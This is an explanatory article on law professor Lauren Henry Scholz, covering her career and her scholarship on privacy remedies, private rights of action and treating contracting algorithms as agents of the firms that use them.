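# Lauren Henry Scholz: legal career and writing on privacy, contracts and algorithms

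## Education, fellowships and career at Florida State University

Lauren Henry Scholz is an American law professor at Florida State University who writes on privacy, contract law and the use of algorithms in making contracts. Scholars and policymakers read her mainly for her arguments that the long-standing law of agency can govern contracts made by software and that people should be able to sue companies that invade their privacy.

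### Private law

Most of this work concerns private law, the law governing relations among people and companies, as opposed to regulation by the state. Its main branches are contract, tort and property. Contract law determines which promises a court will enforce and what a party owes for breaking one. Tort law covers wrongs that don't depend on a prior agreement, such as careless driving, defamation or trespass, and usually lets the injured person claim money for the loss. Property law determines who may use a thing and keep others away from it. Smaller branches include agency law, which determines when the acts of one person, such as an employee or broker, bind another. In the United States, judges made much of this law case by case, and the states have since put parts of it into statutes.

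In practice, private law differs from regulation largely in who brings the case. Suppose a shop loses its customers' card details. A customer may try to sue for a broken promise in the shop's privacy policy, or for carelessness, and any damages go to that customer. A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acts on behalf of the public and can bring its own case whether or not any customer sues. The two overlap when a legislature includes a private right of action in a regulatory statute, which lets individuals sue over violations. According to Florida State University's short profile *Lauren Scholz*, Scholz holds that private law must evolve to deal with automated systems, where traditional notions of consent are often inadequate.

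### Degrees and early work

In her curriculum vitae, Scholz (2025) lists a BA in Ethics, Politics and Economics from Yale University (May 2009) and a law degree (JD) from Harvard Law School (May 2014). Florida State University College of Law's faculty page, *Lauren Scholz*, agrees with her CV on both degrees. After law school, she worked at Yale Law School as a research fellow. The dean's message in Florida State University College of Law's *2018 Florida State Law Magazine* (2018) welcomed her to the faculty "from Harvard and Yale Law", which could be misread as saying that she has a law degree from Yale. She is a member of the New York bar.

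Before becoming an academic, Scholz worked as a law clerk for two advocacy groups, the Massachusetts affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties online. Her CV omits both jobs, but Florida State University College of Law named them when it introduced her to students in its newsletter, *FSU Law Focus* (2017). Her entry in Justia's lawyer directory, *Lauren Henry Scholz*, describes the job at the Center for Democracy and Technology as a summer clerkship.

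### Fellowships at Yale, Harvard and New America

From August 2014 to July 2016, Scholz was a postdoctoral fellow at the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School for the study of law and new technology. Such fellowships give future law teachers time to write and do not lead to a degree. Her author page at the *Iowa Law Review*, which published one of her privacy articles, lists her title at Yale as Knight Law and Media Scholar and Resident Fellow. She has been an affiliate fellow of the project since August 2016.

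She returned to Harvard Law School in September 2016 with two fellowships. One, at the Project on the Foundations of Private Law, lasted until June 2017. The other, at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, lasted until September 2017, by which time she had started at Florida State. In 2016 she was also an Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington. New America's *Smart Rules for Smart Contracts* lists this fellowship and the Harvard private law post together in the present tense, so she held both at the same time.

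### Florida State University

Scholz joined Florida State University College of Law, in Tallahassee, as an assistant professor in May 2017 and became an associate professor with tenure in August 2022. These dates come from her CV. Justia lists each one a month later, but the CV is the better authority.

She is also the McConnaughhay and Rissman Professor, a named chair funded by an endowment and separate from academic rank. James N. McConnaughhay and Steven A. Rissman, who graduated from the law school in 1969 and 1972, established the endowment in 2005. Samuel Wiseman, a scholar of criminal procedure, held the chair before her. Florida State University announced his appointment in *Law professor named McConnaughhay and Rissman Professor of Law* (2014).

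Scholz's CV dates her appointment to the chair to September 2020, almost two years before she had tenure. Other documents support that order. An older version of the CV, Scholz (2019), updated in September of that year, lists her as an assistant professor with no chair. The chair appears beside her name in Florida State University College of Law's *FSU College of Law 2020-2021 Viewbook*, a brochure for applicants, and again in the college's *Faculty Scholarship 2018-2021* (2021), dated August 2021. So she held it at least a year before tenure, though only her CV gives the exact month. Other professors at the college have also held chairs before tenure. *Promotions and Tenures Awarded to FSU Law Professors* (2026) lists three newly tenured professors, all with named chairs, and the college's *Faculty Scholarship 2020-2023* (2023) shows that at least two of them, Nadia Banteka and Jacob Eisler,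 had theirs by August 2023.

The 2026 announcement, published on 27 February, reports one promotion to full professor, Michael Morley's. It does not mention Scholz, and the college's faculty page still lists her as holding the same chair. Her latest documented rank is therefore associate professor with tenure.

### Teaching and outside work

Her first course at Florida State, in autumn 2017, was Sales & Leases. She has since taught Contracts, Commercial Law, Secured Transactions, Privacy and Cybersecurity. Secured transactions are loans backed by assets that the lender can take if the borrower does not pay. Much of the law in the commercial courses comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the American states have enacted with local variations. The 2020-21 brochure lists her Privacy Seminar under civil rights law and social justice. She has chaired the admissions committee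 and, according to Florida State University College of Law's *Faculty*, belongs to the faculty of the college's Institute of Law, Technology & Innovation.

In the 2017 newsletter, Scholz said she was fascinated by "how the law influences corporate and individual behavior outside the courtroom" and hoped to share that interest with her classes. The interest suits a teacher of commercial law, which mostly applies to transactions that never reach a judge.

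Outside her university work, Scholz has been an observer since 2019 on the Uniform Law Commission's committee on the Uniform Commercial Code and emerging technologies. The commission, whose members the state governments appoint, writes model statutes for states to adopt and is one of the Code's two sponsors. Observers can comment on drafts but cannot vote, so the role is evidence of expertise and access but does not make her an author of the committee's texts.

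Since 2018 she has also been a contributing editor for the contracts section of Jotwell, short for *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, where law professors recommend recent scholarship. Scholz lists three reviews she wrote for it between 2018 and 2021, covering an article by Deepa Varadarajan on trade secrets and contract, one by Stacy-Ann Elvy on the trade in consumer data, and one by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler on the state of the common law.

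Jotwell reviewed Scholz's article "Algorithmic Contracts" before it was published in 2017, and so before she became a Jotwell editor. The article treats an algorithm as the agent of the firm that uses it. The reviewer thought it "substantially contributes" to the debate over computer-generated communications by showing how old agency principles could apply. New America reprinted part of the review and mistakenly credited it to Scholz, though the reviewer is a self-described baby boomer who discusses her article in the third person.

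Scholz has repeatedly visited the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society, a research institute in Berlin. The institute's profile of her, *Professor Lauren Scholz*, lists stays from 20 June to 23 August 2021, in a group on data markets, and from 20 May to 19 June 2024, in a group on norm setting and decisions. Her CV lists a third in the summer of 2025. The profile also describes her project on form contracts, which have standard wording and blanks to fill in. Such wording works best when long practice has refined it. Scholz asks what a court should do when the technology has changed greatly since the parties signed. She argues that judges should consider the business, technological and social context as well as the text.

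In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave its Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award to her article on fiduciary duties (duties to act loyally in another's interest) in consumer transactions. In April 2024 she spoke to an AI policy study group at Google DeepMind about AI agents and fiduciary duties. That June she was an invited presenter at the judicial conference of the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, in a session on private access to personal data titled "Data Pirates or Data Watchdogs?". She has also refereed grant applications on algorithmic contracts for the national research funders of Estonia and Poland.

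### From privacy to algorithms

CopyrightX's *Lauren Henry* (2013), a page for a Harvard copyright course, described Scholz in January 2013 as a law student interested in privacy and speech, particularly on social media. It also called her a third-year student, which is hard to reconcile with a degree in May 2014. According to Justia, she was a teaching fellow for a course called Comparative Online Privacy from January to May 2014, her last term at Harvard.

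Harvard's Project on the Foundations of Private Law gave Scholz a fellowship in 2013, while she was still a student and three years before her postdoctoral post with the same project. Her first listed article, published in 2014, discussed how to divide the enforcement of privacy law between courts and administrative agencies. A 2015 article dealt with information privacy and data security. Two more appeared in 2016, one on privacy petitions and the legitimacy of institutions, and the other on privacy as quasi-property, a right to exclude others that arises only from a particular relationship, act or harm.

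Scholz began speaking about algorithms at conferences in 2016. All seven talks on her CV from 2014 and 2015 have "privacy" in the title. On 5 March 2016, she presented a draft of "Algorithmic Contracts" at a meeting for unfinished work on internet law at New York Law School. She then took it to "Unlocking the Black Box", a conference on algorithmic accountability in the professions held at Yale Law School on 1 and 2 April, and to a gathering of intellectual property scholars at Stanford Law School in August. The *Stanford Technology Law Review* published the article in 2017.

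Scholz's postdoctoral year with the Harvard private law project began in September 2016, after all three presentations, so it cannot have been what turned her from privacy towards contracts. The student fellowship of 2013 could have had that influence, as could her two years at Yale among people who studied law and technology. It is reasonable to infer from the dates that she took her method from private law and found a new subject for it at Yale, though Scholz has not said so. Her early articles give this some support, because in them she had already asked whether courts or agencies should protect privacy, which left her well placed to ask what courts could do about contracts made by software.

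Scholz also continued to work on privacy. In May 2016, between the Yale and Stanford presentations, she gave a paper at New York University on remedies for privacy violations, which became an article in 2019. She combined privacy with her work on algorithmic contracts in a May 2018 talk in Lyon, "Smart Contracts and Consumer Privacy" (smart contracts are agreements that software carries out automatically), and in a 2019 book chapter, "Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Privacy". She was still working on both subjects in August 2024, when Florida State University College of Law's *Faculty Scholarship 2021-2024* (2024) listed as forthcoming a chapter on private law and algorithmic governance and an article on punitive damages for privacy wrongs. Punitive damages are money awarded beyond compensation to punish and deter.

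## Privacy as an interest for courts to protect

Scholz subtitled her 2014 article on courts and agencies "Striking a Balance between Judicial and Administrative Enforcement of Privacy Law". In later articles she concentrated on judicial enforcement. Courts were dismissing many privacy suits, and she thought they lacked a clear account of what privacy plaintiffs were defending and what they should receive if they won.

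### A right against particular people

American courts recognise four main privacy torts: intruding on someone's seclusion, using their name or likeness, publicising their private life, and portraying them in a false light. William Prosser, a leading torts scholar, devised the list and included it in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law. At least 35 states have expressly adopted it.

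Courts often struggle to apply these torts in ways that match people's intuitions. Commentators tend to blame the lack of an agreed definition of privacy. In *Privacy as Quasi-Property*, Scholz (2016) thought the bigger problem was that nobody had properly described the interest that a defendant invades. She called this interest quasi-property, which she defined as a "relational entitlement to exclude". A homeowner can exclude everyone, but someone with a quasi-property right has a claim only once a relationship, an action or a harm triggers it, and only against the person responsible. One of her models is trade secret law, under which a company can sue an employee who sells its secret formula but not a rival who works out the same formula independently.

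Suppose a man tells his pharmacist about an illness, and the pharmacist sells the information to an advertiser. His sister guesses the diagnosis from the pill bottles on his kitchen table. If he owned the fact of his illness as he owns his car, he could forbid both of them to use it. On Scholz's model, his relationship with the pharmacist triggers a claim against the pharmacist, but he has no claim against his sister. He would also have a claim against a burglar who photographed the bottles, because the break-in triggers one even without a relationship.

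Owning data would also mean being able to sell it. Solove's *Privacy as Property?* lists possession, transfer, exclusion and commercial exploitation among an owner's usual rights, and argues that protecting privacy as property does not work. Scholz's model requires only a right of exclusion against some people. A 2015 post on the blog *Written Description* called her article an explicit response to Pamela Samuelson, who had rejected the idea of privacy as intellectual property. Balganesh's *Quasi-Property* (2012) had already described quasi-property as the law's way of simulating exclusion by looking at the circumstances of an interaction. Scholz added the argument that it explains all four privacy torts and could help courts adapt them to modern conditions.

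Scholz's model combines parts of two approaches that Bambauer sees behind disagreements over a privacy bill, in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal*'s online Forum. The property approach treats losing control of one's data as a harm in itself. Under the tort approach, nobody starts with a right to exclude others, and the law manages the risks of particular activities. Scholz takes exclusion from the property approach and the need for a trigger from the tort approach.

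Data brokers are the hard case for Scholz because they trade in information about people they have never dealt with. Without a relationship to act as the trigger, the plaintiff must point to a wrongful act or a harm. Scholz says the parties' understandings and social norms set the boundaries, but norms about data trading are unsettled, and courts are often reluctant to find harm.

### Taking the wrongdoer's gain

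Many consumer privacy suits fail in federal court at the motion to dismiss because the plaintiff hasn't shown that the intrusion caused concrete harm. In *Privacy Remedies*, Scholz (2019) argued that courts were wrong to focus on this harm, and that the normal remedy for a privacy wrong should be restitution, which measures relief by the defendant's gain rather than the plaintiff's loss.

An invented example shows the difference between compensation and restitution. A company that runs a weather app promises not to share its users' movements, then sells the location histories of 10,000 people for $30 each. It takes in $300,000 and spends $50,000 preparing the data, which leaves a profit of $250,000. No user loses money or a job, so compensation for financial losses would be zero. Restitution would take the whole profit, or $25 per user. The company would then have no financial reason to break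 its promise if it were caught every time.

Scholz wanted courts to let a case proceed if the plaintiff could show a likely claim to restitution, even if they doubted that the plaintiff could prove compensable harm. She also recommended that plaintiffs routinely include contract or restitution claims in privacy suits. These proposals reflected her view that remedies partly determine what any right is. On this view, legislators who define stronger privacy rights achieve little unless they attach remedies that people can get.

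Chao (2021) made a similar case for using unjust enrichment, the body of law behind restitution, to recover both the profits companies make by breaking their privacy policies and the money they save by skimping on security. Caprice Roberts agreed in a review of the article, but conceded in *Wrongful Gains from Data Breaches* (2020) that restitution "may not be a panacea". Calling restitution the normal remedy is more a proposal than a description of current practice. According to *Gain-based relief for invasion of privacy*, a survey of common law countries, compensation is invariably available where the law treats an invasion of privacy as a wrong, but when a plaintiff should be able to claim the defendant's profit is still open to argument.

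Restitution also doesn't solve the problem that each person's claim may be small. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $25, so the users of the weather app would have to sue as a group, or a statute would have to set a larger fixed sum for each violation.

### Who should enforce privacy law

In 2021 the Florida House of Representatives voted 118 to 1 for a privacy bill that both the state attorney general and individual citizens could enforce. The state Senate removed the citizens' right to sue, the House rejected the weaker version, and the bill died. Scholz used the episode in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) to show how much legislators disagree about the right to sue even when they agree on nearly everything else.

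Scholz disputed an assumption she attributed to many privacy advocates, that better protection depends mainly on giving government more power to punish violators directly. She proposed a hybrid system in which both agencies and individuals can bring cases, as they already do in antitrust, employment and civil rights law.

Scholz argues, in part, that agencies can't keep up with privacy violations. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, and the officials who enforce it usually pursue breaches that affect groups. The Federal Trade Commission has said it needs more resources for privacy work. By March 2019, the Federal Communications Commission had fined robocallers $208 million but collected $6,790.

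Individuals and their lawyers can also find out things that agencies can't. Some wrongs, such as a private sale of consumer records, happen where officials cannot look, while others are visible but take inside knowledge to interpret, as with search engine results. Plaintiffs can investigate both through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. Scholz cites a 2008 study by Robert Lande and Joshua Davis of forty antitrust cases, which found that private lawyers were the first to uncover the violation in almost half.

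Her other main reason is what lawyers call expressive value. She argues that privacy is a matter of personal dignity, so the law shows respect for people by letting them contest a violation themselves. She makes this point most strongly about people whose intimate images others have shared without consent. By January 2022, 48 states and the District of Columbia had laws against this, but only about a dozen states let victims sue. Without that right, a victim depends on a prosecutor to take the case.

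The evidence that hybrid enforcement works better is weaker. Scholz calls three federal statutes, on telemarketing, credit reporting and drivers' records, largely successful. All three set fixed sums for violations, such as $500 for an unlawful telemarketing call and $2,500 for misuse of a driver's record, so victims need not prove a loss. Those sums might explain the success better than hybrid enforcement does. Two of her examples of purely private enforcement, the federal law on video rental records and trade secret law, also work well by her account. She says trade secret law succeeds where the privacy torts fail mainly because plaintiffs can prove harm more easily. The $208 million in fines also suggests that many illegal calls continued despite the telemarketing statute.

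Business groups oppose private suits. Brennan, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, called them inefficient and ineffective in a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. American Action Forum's *A Primer on Data Privacy Enforcement Options* warns that a broad definition of harm could deter innovation by making companies fear overly aggressive enforcement. Scholz replies that legislators can limit the right to sue without abolishing it, for example by granting only a right to an explanation of an algorithm's output or by exempting small companies. She cites research on crime suggesting that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. But she admits that people wronged by an exempt company would have no way to defend their dignity in court.

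Cost is a more practical obstacle. Scholz would have losing defendants pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, as a federal warranty statute already allows, and would raise the sums available. Class actions spread the cost over many people, but lawyers may settle them in their own interest. She also accepts that courts increasingly turn away classes with small claims. For such collective problems, she would rely more on public agencies.

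She also argues that a few stubborn plaintiffs are enough to keep companies careful, even if most of them lose. This is hard to reconcile with her statement elsewhere in the article that a right to sue achieves neither of its purposes if people cannot use it in practice. A company that expects to get nearly every case dismissed has little to fear from a stubborn plaintiff.

Standing is the most serious obstacle, because legislators can't simply remove it. Federal courts hear cases only from plaintiffs with a concrete injury. In *Privacy Injuries and Article III Concreteness* (2020), Ormerod found that since the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Spokeo*, lower courts had refused to enforce parts of several privacy statutes, including the credit reporting law that Scholz counts as a success. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the breach of a statutory right does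 not always count as a concrete injury. Scholz hoped that clear instructions from legislatures would lead judges to hear more privacy cases. After *TransUnion*, that hope is more realistic in state courts, which the federal rule does not bind.

Ormerod later proposed a way around the problem in *Privacy Qui Tam*, which recommends an old form of action in which a private person sues over an injury to society and keeps part of the money recovered. This would still involve the private lawyers and discovery that Scholz values, but the plaintiff would no longer be vindicating a personal right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* calls instead for rebuilding public regulation around the design and scale of data systems.

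In March 2025 the Vermont legislature filed the article under Scholz's name among the witness documents for bill H.342.

### Punishing privacy wrongs

Compensation and restitution are limited to a measured loss or gain. Scholz (2025), in *Privacy and the Punitive Impulse*, asked when courts go further and award punitive damages. She studied three of the four Restatement torts, leaving out false light because most scholars now consider it closer to defamation. She read the cases listed in the Restatement's notes that mentioned punitive damages. She then searched the legal database Westlaw for cases that mentioned one of the three torts and the phrase "punitive damages", and read all those from 1 January 2007 onwards. She chose that date because the Supreme Court had made its main rulings on punitive damages by then.

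This gave her several hundred cases. In the vast majority, the plaintiff lost without any real discussion of punitive damages. She based her analysis on the 52 cases in which the court discussed in substance whether a punitive claim could go forward. She reports that in most of these, plaintiffs who succeeded on privacy also succeeded on punitive damages, but she gives no percentage or count.

Nearly all the plaintiffs were individuals suing alone, and some had no lawyer. Their cases mostly concerned sexual privacy, privacy at work, intrusion into the home and aggressive debt collection. Scholz considers the work and debt cases her most novel finding, since scholars rarely treat either subject as central to privacy. In one Arkansas case, employees of a rental company forced open a woman's front door and took back her television because she was a week behind on payments. The jury awarded her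 $4,590 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages.

Plaintiffs who lost on punitive damages usually lacked standing, had no valid claim or could not show compensable harm. A few won their privacy claims but could not prove malice. In one such case, a Georgia television station promised to hide the identity of a man with AIDS but mistakenly let viewers recognise him. The appeal court upheld $500,000 in compensation but struck out a punitive award of $100 because the station bore him no ill will.

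Scholz also says that requests for punitive damages have become more common in intrusion cases. Her search in June 2023 found 71 cases from 2000 to 2009, 103 from the 2010s and 30 from 2020 onwards. The yearly average rose from about seven to ten, then fell to between eight and nine. The counts don't show whether the share of privacy plaintiffs asking for punitive damages changed.

In the abstract, she claims a "strong correlation" between courts' enforcement of privacy and their readiness to allow punitive damages. She cites three studies of civil cases in general, in which between 4% and 8.8% of winning plaintiffs received punitive damages. Her "most" cannot be compared directly with those figures, because the general studies counted every plaintiff who won, including those who never asked for punitive damages, while Scholz searched only for cases that mentioned them. In a hypothetical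 set of 200 privacy cases won by plaintiffs, if 20 plaintiffs sought punitive damages and 12 received them, the rate would be 60% among those 20 but 6% among all 200, which is within the range found in the general studies.

Some of the successes she counts are not awards either. In one case, over a mortgage company's alleged entry into a woman's home, the court decided only that punitive damages would be possible if the woman proved her claim. A study by Neil Vidmar and Mirya Holman, which Scholz also cites, offers a better comparison. Among plaintiffs who had already won compensation, punitive claims succeeded in 50% of defamation cases, 43% of intentional tort cases and 37% of fraud cases. Privacy may well belong with these, but on this evidence its success rate is not much higher.

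Her reading therefore can't establish a statistical correlation, which would require published counts and the inclusion of winning cases in which nobody mentioned punitive damages. She keeps the list of cases on file. Her reading does support a narrower point about legal doctrine. Two of the three torts require conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and judges used the same facts to find both offensiveness and grounds for punishment. The third tort, use of a name or likeness, has no such requirement, and she found only one punitive award for it. Scholz says she isn't claiming that privacy plaintiffs often receive punitive damages, though her introduction refers to a "relatively high rate" among those who succeed.

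Most of her proposals follow from the doctrinal point and don't depend on the rate. She argues that legislatures should let privacy plaintiffs seek punitive damages without first proving compensable harm, and that plaintiffs should have to show only reckless indifference to the victim, not malice. She is sceptical of general caps on awards and would prefer limits based on the type of privacy wrong.

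Beyond private lawsuits, she suggests that legislatures consider making more privacy wrongs crimes, as most states have done with the sharing of intimate images, though she doesn't specify which wrongs. For harms that are too diffuse for any one person to sue over, or that depend on information the public can't get, she suggests a version of the public trust doctrine, under which government looks after a resource such as navigable water on the public's behalf. The state could then act for whole groups whose data a company had misused. She discusses both ideas briefly. Both leave enforcement to officials, whose limited time and willingness to act were her reasons in 2022 for letting people sue, so they fit her overall position only as additions to private suits.

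Scholz wrote in the 2025 article that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill with a private right of action, "could pass in the current Congress". This was out of date, as a source in her footnote shows. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, so any later law would have to come from a new bill. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law when her article appeared in mid-2025.

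## Algorithms as agents of the firms that use them

Two companies' trading programs can arrange a sale within milliseconds, before anyone at either company knows. In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) asked why such a sale should bind the companies. She argued that the law should treat each program as an agent of the company using it, much as it treats a human broker, but without making the program a legal person.

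### Tools, gap-fillers and negotiators

Scholz defines an algorithmic contract as one in which a party uses an algorithm to determine whether to enter it or on what terms. In the simplest cases the algorithm is a mere tool. A buyer who works out a bid on a spreadsheet still decides what to bid, and contract law handles that without difficulty. Scholz calls an algorithm an artificial agent when a firm delegates to it decisions that change the firm's legal relationships with others.

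An artificial agent may be a gap-filler, which supplies a term the parties deliberately left open. If an airline agrees to buy fuel at whatever price a formula produces on the delivery date, the contract already exists when the formula runs. Agreements to pay the market price on a future date work the same way, so Scholz sees little trouble with gap-fillers unless the parties leave so much open that there is no real agreement.

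A negotiator algorithm acts earlier, choosing which terms to offer or accept. If it is a clear box, people can follow its logic and the firm can foresee the range of likely deals. Using the algorithm may then be enough to show that the firm meant to accept any of those deals. If it is a black box, people cannot in practice follow its logic, sometimes not even afterwards.

Scholz offers airline pricing as a clear case of gap-filling. The airline's algorithm uses the departure date, the number of flights on the route and any big events in the city to produce a fare, which the traveller can accept or reject. By her own definitions this looks more like negotiation, because the algorithm sets the price before there is any contract to complete. Hardly anyone doubts that a ticket binds the airline, even if nobody there could explain the fare. If a price that no employee chose can count as the airline's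 offer, a black box negotiator may fit contract law better than she suggests.

High frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell financial products very quickly, is a better example of negotiation. Some programs carry out a person's order, for instance by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones to get a better price. Others search the market for small opportunities. Either way, the program offers a price or responds to one, and the other side sees only the offer or the refusal. When Scholz wrote, even the lowest estimates put this trading at more than half the volume on American markets. She opens the article with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 9% and investors lost millions of dollars within minutes.

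### Why black box contracts are doubtful

Scholz thinks that courts applying ordinary contract law would probably not enforce a contract negotiated by a black-box algorithm. Her main reason is mutual assent, the requirement that both parties agree. Courts judge assent by the parties' conduct rather than their private thoughts. But she says the conduct must show an intention to accept particular terms, not just a general wish to do business.

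Suppose a fund tells its stock-picking program to make money, and the program buys 5,000 shares in a shipping company. The fund's analysts set the goal but could not have predicted the purchase. In Scholz's view, the fund did not agree to buy those shares when it switched on the program. An instruction as vague as "buy if it serves our interests" resembles an illusory promise, which commits no one to anything.

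Scholz distinguishes contracts made by algorithms from boilerplate, the standard terms that people accept without reading. Someone who accepts boilerplate, she argues, has chosen not to read a text that exists, whereas nobody can read what a black box has yet to decide. That is true when the firm starts the program. But by the time the program sends an offer, the offer has a definite price and quantity, and a court that assessed assent at that moment could treat the offer as the firm's own. Much of her case therefore depends on when the firm has to show its intention.

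She also doubts that there is consideration, which requires each side to give something as part of a bargain. She asks whether firms have bargained at all when algorithms do the bargaining, particularly on both sides. This argument is weaker, because the fund pays money and receives shares whoever settled the price, and a firm that bargains through an employee still gives consideration. The difficulty is whether the algorithm's bargaining counts as the firm's act, which is again the problem of assent.

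Courts sometimes relax these requirements for commercial parties because they assume a sophisticated company knows what it is doing. Scholz thinks this assumption fails for black-box algorithms, because firms value them for emergent behaviour, useful results that their makers could not have predicted. She says a court would have to pretend either that the algorithm is a mere tool or that the company could foresee what it would do in order to enforce the contracts under existing law.

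### The electronic transactions statute

Scholz disagreed with the many lawyers who would say that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already makes contracts formed by algorithms enforceable. The Act, a 1999 model law that 47 states had adopted when she wrote, gives electronic records and signatures the same force as paper ones. She pointed out that its drafters wanted to stop the choice of medium from affecting the result, so an agreement that would fail on paper for lack of assent should not succeed merely because it is electronic. She also feared that enforcing such contracts automatically would make fraud easier and leave firms with little reason to watch their algorithms.

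Her argument fits the Act's purpose better than its text. In the 2026 blog post *Agentic...Zombies?*, the contracts scholar David Hoffman quotes section 14, under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Hoffman reads this as a rule that attributes the program's actions to the firm that deployed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also says the Act suggests that purchases by AI systems can be valid. The Act now applies in 49 states. Courts can still set such contracts aside for fraud or mistake, but where the Act applies, it is hard to argue that black box contracts are probably unenforceable.

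### Authorisation and ratification

Under agency law, a firm (the principal) can authorise its purchasing manager, expressly or by implication, to make deals that bind the firm. If the manager exceeds that authority, the firm can ratify the deal by accepting it afterwards. Scholz would apply the same rules to algorithms. She calls an algorithm a constructive agent because it is not a person and has no legal interests of its own. The law would treat it as an agent only to work out what its user has agreed to.

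Scholz expects firms to rely mostly on ratification, since they can rarely authorise decisions they cannot predict. Ratification requires objective evidence that the firm knew what the algorithm had done and chose to accept it. She suggests that a firm could run a second program that reports in real time on what the algorithm is doing, with theories about why. Alternatively, the firm could insure against the algorithm's unpredictability or have a person approve every transaction.

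Only human approval of a particular deal clearly shows that the firm knew of it and accepted it, but requiring approval would end trading in milliseconds. Reports from a monitoring program prove little about what the firm knew if nobody reads them. Insurance shows that the firm expected some surprises, but not that it knew about any particular one.

Ratification also seems to let a firm keep its good deals and reject the bad ones. Suppose an algorithm exceeds its authority in 100 trades, of which 60 gain the firm $1,000 each and 40 lose it $1,000 each. If all the trades stand, the firm makes $20,000. If it can ratify the winners and reject the rest, it makes $60,000, and the counterparties to the 40 rejected trades lose the $40,000 they expected to gain.

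Agency law has a partial answer in apparent authority. A principal must honour an unauthorised deal if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Connecting a program to an exchange would often have that effect. Scholz relies instead on incentives. A firm that wants to enforce its contracts must produce evidence of its intent, and it will be bound by the same evidence when it regrets a contract. This should work for a firm that needs reliable contracts every day, but less well for one facing a single ruinous trade, which might be better off having kept no records.

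Hoffman describes the opposite danger, that a firm may ratify too much. In his example, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the company to indemnify its suppliers. On Monday the staff receive the goods and pay the invoices as usual. By accepting the benefits, the company may have ratified terms that nobody there has seen, and pleading ignorance could look like wilful blindness.

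### The DAO

Scholz applies her theory to The DAO, an investment fund that existed as code on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, with no bank in charge. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO to back cryptocurrency start-ups. An attacker then exploited weaknesses in the code to take about $50 million. Some users thought the attacker had simply carried out valid smart contracts, while others thought the attacker had used the system wrongfully. Ethereum reversed the transfer, and a rival version, Ethereum Classic, left it in place.

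Scholz thinks The DAO's contracts would probably fail under existing law because the investors' intentions were too remote from what the code did. Under her approach, the code could be the investors' agent, in which case they could not recover their money from the attacker, who could even sue for breach of contract if the money did not arrive. She calls this position "rather harsh" but thinks it would encourage people who create and fund such organisations to take care. She leaves open whether courts might refuse enforcement on policy grounds or decide that some code is not a contract.

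The investors do not seem to meet Scholz's own test for ratification. She gives no evidence that they knew of the transfer when it happened or chose to accept it, and reversing a transfer is the opposite of ratifying it. The contract could bind them only if they authorised the code in advance by buying into a fund that would do whatever its code did. But earlier in the article she uses the same investors as an example of consent too general to form a contract.

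Her policy argument supports the result better. She wants losses to fall on whoever could have prevented them most cheaply, and cites *Zanac v. Frazier Neon Signs* (1975), in which a court held a company to a contract that its assistant manager had no authority to make. The company was best placed to control its managers. This is a sensible reason to hold a firm to its algorithm's deals, but it applies whatever the firm knew or intended, so the evidence of knowledge she demands is unnecessary.

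The DAO is also an odd example of a black box, because the attacker used a flaw that people could find by reading the code. A machine-learning system may baffle the people who built it even if it has no such flaw.

### Intent in market manipulation

Scholz hopes that the agency view would also help regulators. She draws on Gregory Scopino, a former employee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. He described trading algorithms that routinely engage in illegal practices. The commission struggles to bring cases because the rules require specific intent or recklessness, and what the algorithm does is too remote from anything its owner had in mind. Scholz complains that firms presume they intended each trade when they want to enforce it, but escape liability for lack of intent when the trade is fraudulent. If the algorithm were the firm's agent, she argues,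 the commission could attribute the required intent to the firm.

This does not quite follow. Agency law can attribute a human broker's dishonest purpose to the firm when the broker places fake orders to mislead other traders, but an algorithm that is not a person may have no purpose to attribute. A firm can also intend a sale to be binding without intending to deceive the market.

Her proposal for monitoring is more promising. If a firm leaves its program running after receiving reports that it keeps placing and cancelling orders in a suspicious pattern, those reports are evidence of the firm's own knowledge or recklessness. They would be useful in court whether or not the program legally counted as an agent.

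### Rival theories

In its 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute took the view that Scholz rejects. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the relevant comment on section 1.04, under which computer programs cannot be principals or agents at common law and are, "at present", "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt observes that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the drafters cited one article in support of their view and none of the earlier scholarship against it.

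The tool view is simple to apply, because a firm answers for its machine without any inquiry into ratification. Scholz objects that it does not account for how far an algorithm's choices can depart from anything the firm decided. But her authority for calling algorithms more than tools is weak. She cites a 1992 federal decision about an algorithm that rated the safety of trucking companies. The court was deciding whether the government had to disclose the algorithm, not whether anyone had made a contract.

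The idea of software agents without legal personality predates Scholz's work. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose 2009 article she cites, had included it in a list of six possible solutions, one step short of making software a legal person. Kolt credits the term "constructive agents" to both their 2011 book and her article. A short piece in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, defends a similar position, arguing that agency status would mainly protect the people who use programs or deal with them. Scholz's contribution lies more in her classification and in linking enforceability to a firm's evidence of intent.

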